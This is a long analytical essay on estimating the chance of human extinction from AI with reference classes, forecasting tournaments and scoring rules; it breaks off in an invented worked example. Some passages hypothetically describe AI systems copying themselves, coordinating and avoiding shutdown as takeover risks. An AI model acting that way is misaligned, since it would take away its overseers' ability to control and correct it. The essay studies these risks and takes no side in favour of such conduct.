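No invention has caused human extinction, yet Freitas-Groff estimates the risk from a new technology at 3.9%, based on past inventions. From a list of historic inventions, he picked those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. He then applied the Jeffreys prior, which gives a probability of 1/(2n + 2) after *n* such inventions and no extinctions.

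He counts past inventions in three ways. When he groups similar inventions into categories, the estimate is 5%, which implies about nine categories. When he counts each invention separately, there are about 81 and the estimate falls to 0.6%. Finally, he takes the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly call extinction risks and applies it to past inventions. This implies about seven inventions and gives an estimate of 6.3%.

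As with presidents who had never seized power, the whole estimate comes from the prior, and the uniform prior would give 9% for nine categories. But while we could agree on how many presidents there had been, the count of threatening inventions depends on whether, for example, dynamite and nitroglycerin are two threats or one, and on which inventions would have frightened a reasonable person at the time.

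Freitas-Groff also asks how high the risk per invention could have been. If each of nine threatening inventions had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would have had only a 1% chance (0.6⁹) of surviving all nine. With 81 inventions, a 5.5% risk from each gives the same 1% chance of survival. The history of inventions is therefore good evidence against the view that threatening technologies usually cause extinction, but we can't use it to distinguish a risk of 1% from a risk of one in a million.

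He suggests treating even the 3.9% as something of an upper limit, because it starts from a 50% chance of extinction and doesn't account for how long humans have been around. That would be sensible if AGI were a typical member of the reference class. Someone who thinks AGI is more dangerous than the printing press will reply that averaging over past inventions leaves out what makes AGI more dangerous.

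### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff concludes that reference classes support estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. He doesn't show how he chose the two ends, but both are close to numbers in his tables. Known extinction threats average about 1 in 19,000. For the high end, 67% of the genera of megafauna died out after humans arrived, and dividing by the four genera of great apes gives 17%, or 1 in 6. Forecasters who class AGI as another extinction threat will therefore get an estimate near the bottom of the range, and those who class it as a new dominant species will get one near the top.

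His fifty-year figures start when AGI arrives, so they describe the risk by 2070 only if AGI arrives very soon. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving early enough should roughly halve the figures to estimate the risk by 2070.

In Freitas-Groff's results, the share of resources that AI would control ranges from 5% to 60%, much higher than the chance of extinction. This surprised him, but it makes sense given the record, since humans and organizations have taken over much of the world and most other species are still here. Control of resources isn't always harmful, though. The figure would include both an economy in which obedient AI systems do a third of the work and one in which people had permanently lost control.

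### The case against putting a number on it

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should ignore all such estimates. They argue that a probability isn't credible without evidence. For example, nobody would take them seriously if they simply announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They see three ways a forecaster could persuade a skeptic, and argue that none works for extinction from AI.

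The forecaster could use induction, which means estimating the probability from past cases. A car insurer does this with accidents among similar drivers, and can tolerate a 20% change in the estimate from choosing a different class of drivers. Extinction from AI has no comparable reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, and conclude that none of these shows whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

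The forecaster could instead deduce a probability from a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is Sherlock Holmes, who gives himself exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a thief because he has worked out that the thief is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. They accept that scientists can estimate the extinction risk from asteroids by combining theory and observation. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help physicists work out how large an impact would darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Some researchers have estimated when AGI will arrive by comparing computers to brains, but their assumptions are much less well supported, and the estimates don't address whether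 people would lose control of AGI.

That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as a guess that the forecaster doesn't have to explain. They discuss a months-long tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts estimated 12% or more, at least a hundred times what the lowest quarter of superforecasters estimated. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. They add that a good track record can't show whom to believe, because nobody can measure a forecaster's skill on events this rare.

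They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In a footnote, they decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they say the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict freedom.

A government that bans the open release of AI models takes something away from people who would have benefited. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, in a liberal democracy, it owes those people reasons they could not reasonably reject, and that a controversial guess about the risk of extinction is not such a reason, even if a group of experts shares it. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to companies, and they think governments can use forecasts of less exotic things, such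 as AI's effect on jobs.

### Similarity is a matter of degree

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". No class is clearly correct even for car accidents, and they place events on a spectrum that runs from coin tosses through accidents to geopolitics, with extinction from AI at the far end. This weakens the claim that AI has no reference class at all. They have to show that extinction from AI lies beyond the point where estimates become useless, and that point depends on the decision. An error of a factor of ten would bankrupt an insurer, but someone deciding whether to keep a fire extinguisher in the kitchen can be wrong by that much and still make the right choice.

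Freitas-Groff makes a related reply to the complaint that people on two sides will simply throw different classes at each other, which forecasters call reference class tennis. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the exercise at least reveals which ones a person needs in order to reach a high or a low number. In his tables, only the megafauna give an estimate much above 50% for extinction itself. (The 58.5% for recalled cars counts any defect serious enough for a recall.)

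The range also excludes some views, at least as starting points. Someone who starts at 1 in 6 and ends at 80% needs evidence 20 times as likely if AGI will kill everyone as if it won't. If they started at 1 in 10,000, the factor would have to be 40,000. Freitas-Groff thinks the reference classes give some reason to doubt probabilities in the middle or upper double digits. He also thinks they refute the view that extinction from AI is like Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance matters only because the stakes are infinite.

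Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a range is too wide to settle whether to restrict AI development, though it is still informative. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is equivalent to an average loss of 800,000 lives, or 16,000 a year over fifty years. That would justify a good deal of safety research and some regulation, since the US benchmark for an acceptable cancer risk is one in a million, but it would be a weak case for halting a technology that might save more lives than that. A 1 in 6 chance is equivalent to 1.3 billion deaths, which would justify almost any measure that worked. Counting future generations would make the expected loss enormous even at the low end, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard that reasoning as another Pascal's wager.

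The same uncertainty is a problem for their advice. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that governments should also check that their policies would be good if the risk turned out to be high. This reply seems fair. The demand for justification does favor leaving people free when the evidence is poor, but it only assigns the burden of proof and provides no evidence about how dangerous AI is.

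Another reader pointed out that every estimate of the probability of extinction from AI includes a forecast of how hard people will try to prevent it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making a product that people will buy. The animals in Freitas-Groff's main reference class had no say in the design of humans, and he gives this as a reason why his estimates may be too high.

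### Matching a technology to the causes of past catastrophes

Steinhardt's essay on catastrophes offers a way to use history without deciding which reference class AGI belongs to. He points out that of the great many technologies people have developed, none has directly caused a catastrophe on his list. Newness alone is therefore no reason to expect disaster, and the risk depends on whether a technology has something in common with the things that did cause catastrophes.

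Steinhardt looked at the causes of mass deaths of people and extinctions of other species. The main ones were natural events that start on a huge scale, self-replicating organisms to which their victims have not adapted, and groups of people who coordinate to take land, resources or power. Several of these causes often combined. According to the leading theory of the Black Death, a changing climate drove rodents towards populated areas, and famine had already weakened the people who caught the disease.

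Most predators and diseases never wipe out a species, and Steinhardt's explanation is useful for judging new threats. Prey evolve defenses as their predators improve. If the prey become rare anyway, the predators starve and the prey recover. A disease that kills nearly all its hosts has nowhere left to spread. Extinction usually requires a newcomer that its victims have had no time to adapt to and that can survive without them. Human hunters met both conditions in the Americas and Australia, because they arrived suddenly and could eat something else when the large animals became scarce. By Freitas-Groff's figures, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out there, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for much longer.

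Most inventions have nothing in common with the causes on this list. A railway, for example, doesn't copy itself or take land by itself. Engineered diseases clearly match, since they copy themselves and our bodies may have no defenses against them. Nuclear weapons also match, because they make wars worse and could have effects like those of a huge natural disaster. Steinhardt thinks that AI matches several causes at once. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, developers could train many AI systems to coordinate better than people do, and job losses could lead to political unrest. He also lists points in AI's favor, such as its potential to help with famine and climate change, but notes that many harmless technologies could offer similar help, while almost none of them can copy themselves and coordinate.

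He concludes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. The 5% comes from the record, but the 10% is his own judgment, so his method is not the kind Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. The matching can also mislead. Computer viruses copy themselves, and computers often have no defense against a new one, but no computer virus has killed 1% of humanity. A forecaster in the 1980s who used only those two features would have greatly overestimated the danger.

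Still, he gives a skeptic specific points to dispute. One is whether AI could survive without us, since he found that most extinctions caused by another species require this kind of independence. AI systems run on electricity and chips that people produce, so for now a system that wiped out humanity would soon stop working, much like a predator that had eaten all its prey. That protection would disappear if machines could run the power stations and chip factories themselves.

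## How forecasters who rely on base rates have scored on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2022 tournament to show how far forecasters disagree about extinction, but it also included questions about the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, so we can now check how well people who rely on base rates have forecast AI progress, but not how well they have forecast extinction.

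### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. It recruited 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biological risks. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Posts by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, which must be right, because Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering one question.

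Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts and wrote up their reasons in teams. The institute gave prizes for good written reasons, and it could reward accuracy directly on questions with early answers. For anything after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will answer, and the best predictors score highest. This rewards accuracy only if hard work brings people closer to the truth and there is no easier way to guess what others will say. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method worked in a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies but doubt that it works for extinction caused by AI, where extra effort may turn up no useful evidence.

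Hadshar reports these medians for AI. The tournament counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

People who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Hadshar warns against reading much into this. Superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

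The experts weren't a random sample of their fields either, a point participants and readers discussed in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

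In a separate survey of the public, described in the same discussion, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller for experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could account for the whole gap between 0.38% and 3%.

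### Base rates in the written reasons

In their written reasons, the teams appealed to at least two records, the record of human survival and the record of AI predictions. One team wrote that killing nearly everyone would be very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", because of the logistics. Several teams pointed out that earlier forecasts of AGI had failed, and one concluded that AI experts and enthusiasts tend to be far too optimistic.

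Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, often heard this second argument. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account of the tournament. He writes that someone who followed AI through news headlines would see 75 years of hype in which AI always seemed about 30 years away. Skeptics also mentioned technologies such as the internet, which had raised economic growth less than people predicted. McCluskey couldn't get many of them to look closely at why he thought 2022 was different.

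A record of failed predictions is a good reason to discount the next prediction by the same sort of person, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to improve slowly. Those predictions could have been wrong about the date of AGI while AI systems were getting steadily better. Somebody forecasting a test score can look at past scores on the test instead of the record of failed predictions.

Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed about events with a long record, and disagreed more about events with no precedent. They had similar forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the history of natural plagues implies about a 20% chance of a catastrophic one by 2100. Experts said 8% and superforecasters 4%, both lower, presumably because medicine has improved.

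### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published in September 2025, gives the first results. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

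Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
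| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so one of them happening doesn't by itself make the forecast a mistake, but these forecasts all missed in the same direction. The four results clearly aren't independent, because one general speed-up in AI would raise all four scores. Treated as a single surprise, they favor the experts' view of AI progress by only about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and they would favor that view by about 65 to 1.

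Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology, where both groups expected faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Expecting slow change therefore helped superforecasters on climate technology and hurt them on AI, which may partly explain why the two groups scored equally overall.

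### Base rates or the wrong trend?

Base rates may have done better on AI than the participants' scores suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute also scored two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Over all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat either rule. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule.

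Both rules are pure outside views, since they use no theory of the subject. The questions were easy for them, as the institute points out, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Their overall score still suggests that people who departed from the record lost accuracy more often than they gained it, though it doesn't show how the rules did on the four AI questions.

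Forecasters also have to choose which trend to use. Suppose a model scores 10% on a test one year, 20% the next and 40% the year after. Predicting no change gives 40% for the fourth year, adding the average yearly gain gives 55%, adding the latest gain gives 60%, and doubling again gives 80%. All four forecasts use the same three scores and no inside knowledge of AI. Doubling can't work in the fifth year, because it would give a score of 160%, but it may be the best of the four forecasts for the fourth year.

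Superforecasters in 2022 seem to have picked trends that were too flat. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, according to Astral Codex Ten, while a leak in 2023 put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. The cost of training runs doesn't depend on any scientific breakthrough, so it should have been one of the easier AI quantities to extrapolate.

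Later forecasts of benchmark scores were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast was about right on two difficult tests, RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. After reading the few dozen explanations that respondents gave, Epoch AI thinks the Cybench forecasts were too low partly because people focused on the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in its past scores, and partly because they expected AI companies to be more reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

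Forecasters' main mistake in 2022 seems to have been starting from past disappointments with AI. Those who did so did badly, and they would probably have done better starting from recent test scores. Some people who expected fast progress had expected it for decades, so this doesn't vindicate all of them.

Experts may still be making the same mistake. The institute now regularly surveys a panel that began with 339 specialists in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The same panel's median date for AGI is 2050, if AGI comes this century. The panel's errors on benchmarks are a reason to move that date earlier, but nobody knows by how much.

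### Eight weeks of argument

Few people changed their minds during the tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

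After the results came out in July 2023, critics also attributed them to participants having too many questions and too little time to understand the arguments about AI. The institute had already brought together 22 people in April and May to discuss only the risk from AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were skeptics, including nine superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, whom the organizers found through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

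The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups were asked for the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

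Even the drop from 25% to 20% owed little to the skeptics' arguments. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, three of them because, they said, politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Rosenberg and colleagues report that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between them.

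The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the organizers' measure, the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

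That sounds disappointing, but simple arithmetic shows why a large gap is hard to close. Suppose a worried expert is at 25%, a skeptic is at 1%, and both think there is a 20% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous abilities. If they do, the expert will move to 45% and the skeptic to 3.4%. If they don't, the two will move to 20% and 0.4%. The gap afterwards is either 41.6 points or 19.6, and its average is

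0.2 × 41.6 + 0.8 × 19.6 = 24 points,

which is exactly where it started. Each person's possible later estimates have to average out to the current one, or they should change it already. When two people agree on the probability of each test result, the average gap can't shrink, whatever the test is. The groups often did agree about the near future, so there was little for events before 2030 to settle between them.

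The two groups also agreed on some long-term questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried experts a 40% chance, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 among the worried experts and 2450 among the skeptics.

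Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to differences in worldview. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried experts trusted such arguments more and started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. In effect, both sides used a base rate, with the skeptics counting years in which nothing drastic happened and the worried experts counting arrivals of a more intelligent species. Neither side switched to the other's base rate after eight weeks of discussion.

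The study had only 22 participants, all hand-picked, so its results can't be used to estimate how common each view is. They are better evidence that the disagreement can persist after a serious attempt to resolve it. "Skeptic" is also a relative term, since one skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Forecasts over 25 years

Most of what we know about superforecasters comes from questions that resolve within about two years. Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, and his colleagues tested longer-range forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered two things that rarely change: which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie.

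Specialists beat generalists in forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. So knowledge of a subject can help even over 25 years, though not on every subject, and a specialist's confidence doesn't show whether it will.

Tetlock and colleagues also checked how different historical outcomes would have changed the scores. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the specialists' lead would have grown, while a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated it. A ranking of forecasters on rare events can depend on a single event that happened or nearly happened. The study could score forecasts about many countries, but forecasts about humanity as a whole can be scored against only one outcome.

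### A hundred million forecasts

Suppose AI hasn't killed everyone by 2100. The superforecasters' median probability for that outcome was 99.62%, and the experts' was 97%. Someone who initially trusted the two groups equally should then favor the superforecasters by 50.7% to 49.3%. Raising the 50.7% to 95% would take about 110 separate dangers with the same forecasts, none of which came true.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is also hopeless to try to find out who is good at forecasting rare events in general. They use two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probabilities of the events they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance.

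Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster gets the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Zero is perfect, and lower is worse. Take an event with a true chance of 0.1%. If it doesn't happen, G does worse than F by ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.009. If it does happen, G does better by ln 10, or 2.3. On average G loses

0.999 × 0.009 − 0.001 × 2.3 ≈ 0.007

on such a question. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so G's average loss over all questions is about 0.000025. Luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.5, which is 20,000 times as much.

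Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion. (The arithmetic above gives nearer two billion for the logarithmic score, but nobody will answer that many questions either.)

These numbers are so large partly because they assume that F and G forecast different events, so one of them may draw easier questions. If both answer the same questions, they score identically on every event with a true probability above 1%, and most of the difference due to luck disappears. A little over 100,000 questions would then be enough, or roughly 1,100 if every event had a true probability below 1%. A large organization could write 1,100 questions about unlikely events, such as rare accidents and freak weather. Narayanan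 and Kapoor's claim that nobody can detect overestimates of rare events is therefore too strong, but skill at forecasting rare accidents might not carry over to extinction from AI.

They also point out that the logarithmic score penalizes errors in the other direction very severely. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages people who are unsure to report the high end of their range. To some extent, people who are unsure should do this even when nobody is scoring them. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%, which is half the high figure but 5,000 times the low one.

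### What short-run scores can show

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of each long-term risk, including extinction. This may partly reflect noise, since 38 questions are a rough measure of skill and the scores mix AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. But neither side can cite the result as evidence that the better forecasters agree with it.

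The scores are more useful for judging the separate steps of an argument. Anyone whose low estimate of extinction risk rests on slow AI progress should raise it, because progress has been faster than they expected. Most superforecasters wouldn't raise theirs much. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, their median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The median for the AI experts who responded rose from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters were wrong about when AGI will arrive, correcting that alone would leave them well below the experts. The rest of the gap concerns what happens after AGI arrives, which benchmark scores don't directly measure.

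The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five of the experts answered. Such a statement would favor the experts' view of AI timelines by nine to one, while its absence would favor the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought AGI by 2030 was unlikely.

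## How to choose and combine reference classes

The skeptics and the worried experts who debated AI for eight weeks disagreed partly about method. Forecasters have argued for years about when a record of past cases should outweigh what people know about the current case, and about what to do when estimates from different records differ by a factor of 100.

### Managers who think their project is unique

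The easiest way to dismiss a record of past cases is to say that the new case is unlike any of them. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) examines how often this is true of IT projects, and how projects turn out when their managers believe it is. The paper defines uniqueness bias as the tendency of planners and managers to see their projects as one of a kind.

Bent Flyvbjerg studies why large projects go over budget. He and his team contacted 365 organizations, 34 of which shared records of estimated and actual costs. The team then interviewed the leaders of 219 completed projects, which had cost from $77,000 to $4.5 billion. Each leader rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

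Cost data were available for 167 of the projects. Each extra point on the scale went with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points larger, so projects rated 10 overran by about 45 points more than projects rated 1. The 95% range for one point is wide, from about 1 to 9 percentage points. The chance of an overrun of 76% or more rose from 1% at the bottom of the scale to 37% at the top. (That 37% comes from a fitted curve, and the coefficients they publish give about 30%.)

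Managers had rated 59 of the projects at 7 or higher, and the team found a similar project in the same organization or industry for every one of them. One manager at a logistics company gave a 10 to installing a standard warehouse package because nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before, although the company already ran it at nearly 1,000 other sites.

The study found no significant link between perceived uniqueness and either delays or the benefits delivered, though it had benefit data for only 38 projects. The managers also gave their ratings after the projects were over. A manager who has spent twice the budget has a motive to call the project unique, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that they can't statistically rule out that overruns influenced the ratings. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues are less careful in *The Uniqueness Trap*, a magazine article about the study, which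 says that "the uniqueness bias was the cause of the overruns".

These were ordinary projects whose managers overlooked the precedents, so the study can't show how to forecast something that has none. Flyvbjerg and his team doubt that such projects exist. They point out that NASA's leaders thought earlier spaceflights had supplied the basic knowledge for the Moon landings, and that hundreds of managers on their courses have failed to name a truly unique project. But a precedent is easy to find if a loose resemblance is enough. Their precedents for text messaging include the telegraph and the fax machine. From these, the inventors might have inferred that growth would be slow and then fast, but not how many people would end up sending texts.

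A better way to use an imperfect class is to treat it as an upper or lower bound. A forecaster can do this whenever they can defend the direction of the error, even if they have no idea of its size. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants, which no country had done with a whole fleet. His consultants thought the project was less likely to overspend than Flyvbjerg's data showed for roads, bridges and railways, which people have been building for centuries. The official found this absurd. He proposed treating the transport figures as a floor, collecting money from the nuclear industry on that basis, and adjusting the payments as people learned more about dismantling reactors. He was also using the inside view, because defending the direction of the error takes an argument about causes.

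Flyvbjerg's later work gives a reason not to group all projects together. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, compares IT with 22 other types of project and finds that IT's cost risk is higher. A bank that based its budget for new software on the record of all projects would therefore set aside too little.

### Should a base rate end the argument?

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, complains that people use base rates to stop arguments that should continue. He thinks a base rate can settle the matter when the new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble one another. For example, a student who finished the last three homework assignments a day or two before the deadline will probably do the same with the next one, even if the student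 says this time is different. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone has a similar enough set of past cases for AI that improves itself.

Yudkowsky's evidence is that people choose very different reference classes. Robin Hanson had counted the jumps in growth that came with animal brains, human hunters, farming and industry, and extrapolated that after the next jump the economy would double every week or two. Another writer classed the idea of such a jump with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, he claimed, had ever come true. Yudkowsky himself, if he had to pick, would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, after which nothing carried on as before. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say that it belonged to their class. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis", and he would rather reason from causes, even if his predictions are vague.

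Hanson, evidently the author of a reply in the comments, says he had discussed Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to end the conversation. He sees the two views as the ends of a continuum. He would judge each side's abstractions by how well they have worked before, and he asks Yudkowsky to show how well "intelligence" and "self-improving" have worked. Freitas-Groff, who compared six reference classes for AGI, replies to Yudkowsky that a base rate should start the conversation. He adds that good base rates often feel wrong, so a feeling that AI doesn't fit a reference class is a poor reason to reject its base rate.

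Yudkowsky is right that the experiments supporting the outside view involve tasks like writing essays and Christmas shopping. Nobody has shown that extrapolating from four jumps in growth works better than thinking about how AI would improve itself. But his causal reasoning about self-improving AI hasn't been tested either, which is a reason for both sides to be less confident. He also suggests writing out the past events as bare facts, without labels such as "growth mode", to see how much we still seem to learn from them about the case at hand.

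Some of the confusion arises because people use the phrase "outside view" for many different methods. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists those he has heard, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines is on both his outside-view and inside-view lists. He guesses that only a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and he worries that the other methods get an undeserved reputation from sharing the name. He quotes an argument that we have to use the outside view for AGI because nobody has seen AGI take off. Kokotajlo calls this exactly backwards, because the outside view would work much better if we had seen it happen many times.

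Kokotajlo wants people to drop both terms and name the method they are using. A reviewer on the same site finds the distinction helpful and would only ask people to be more specific. Kokotajlo calls this very sensible but stands by his stronger proposal. Being specific seems to be enough, since a reader can check that nine of 58 presidential terms ended early but can't check a claim like "the outside view says it's unlikely."

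Some people go to the other extreme and reject every comparison. *but ai is different* (2026), an essay on Substack, argues that the case for AI as a threat to human existence depends on the premise that AI differs in kind from everything before it. When a skeptic cites a precedent, the believer replies that superintelligence lies outside the sample. When the skeptic mentions an obstacle, the believer replies that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around it. Because nobody has specified the future system in detail, the believer can always say that it differs from the precedent in whatever way the argument requires. The essay concludes that no observation could count against the premise, and that this is why people who know the same facts give probabilities as far apart as 1% and 50%.

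This is a fair complaint about some arguments, but people who claim that AI is different can make the claim testable by saying what the difference is and what should follow from it. For example, companies' hiring could contradict the claim that AI differs from electricity because it can replace the last worker in a process. The complaint also applies to skeptics who class AI as a normal technology whatever it turns out to do.

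### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to build the first plant that stores energy in a new chemical, and people in the next town want to know how dangerous it is. The figures in this example are invented.

The town first has to define the event and the unit precisely enough that two people going through the same records would count the same cases. It chooses an accident that forces an evacuation within ten years of a plant's opening, so the unit is one plant's first ten years. The choice of unit can matter a great deal when there is little data. For example, the doomsday argument uses our position in human history to estimate how long humanity will last, and some versions count years while others count people. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, report estimates from the argument that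 range from a less than 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century. The unit is one of several assumptions behind that gap.

Next, the town's engineers list the reference classes before anyone calculates a base rate. Once people have seen the numbers, they can easily find reasons to drop a class whose answer they dislike. The engineers choose three classes and then count:

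| Reference class | Plants | Accidents | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All licensed industrial sites | 12,000 | 12 | 0.1% |
| Plants that store flammable gas | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| First plants of a new type | 15 | 3 | 20% |

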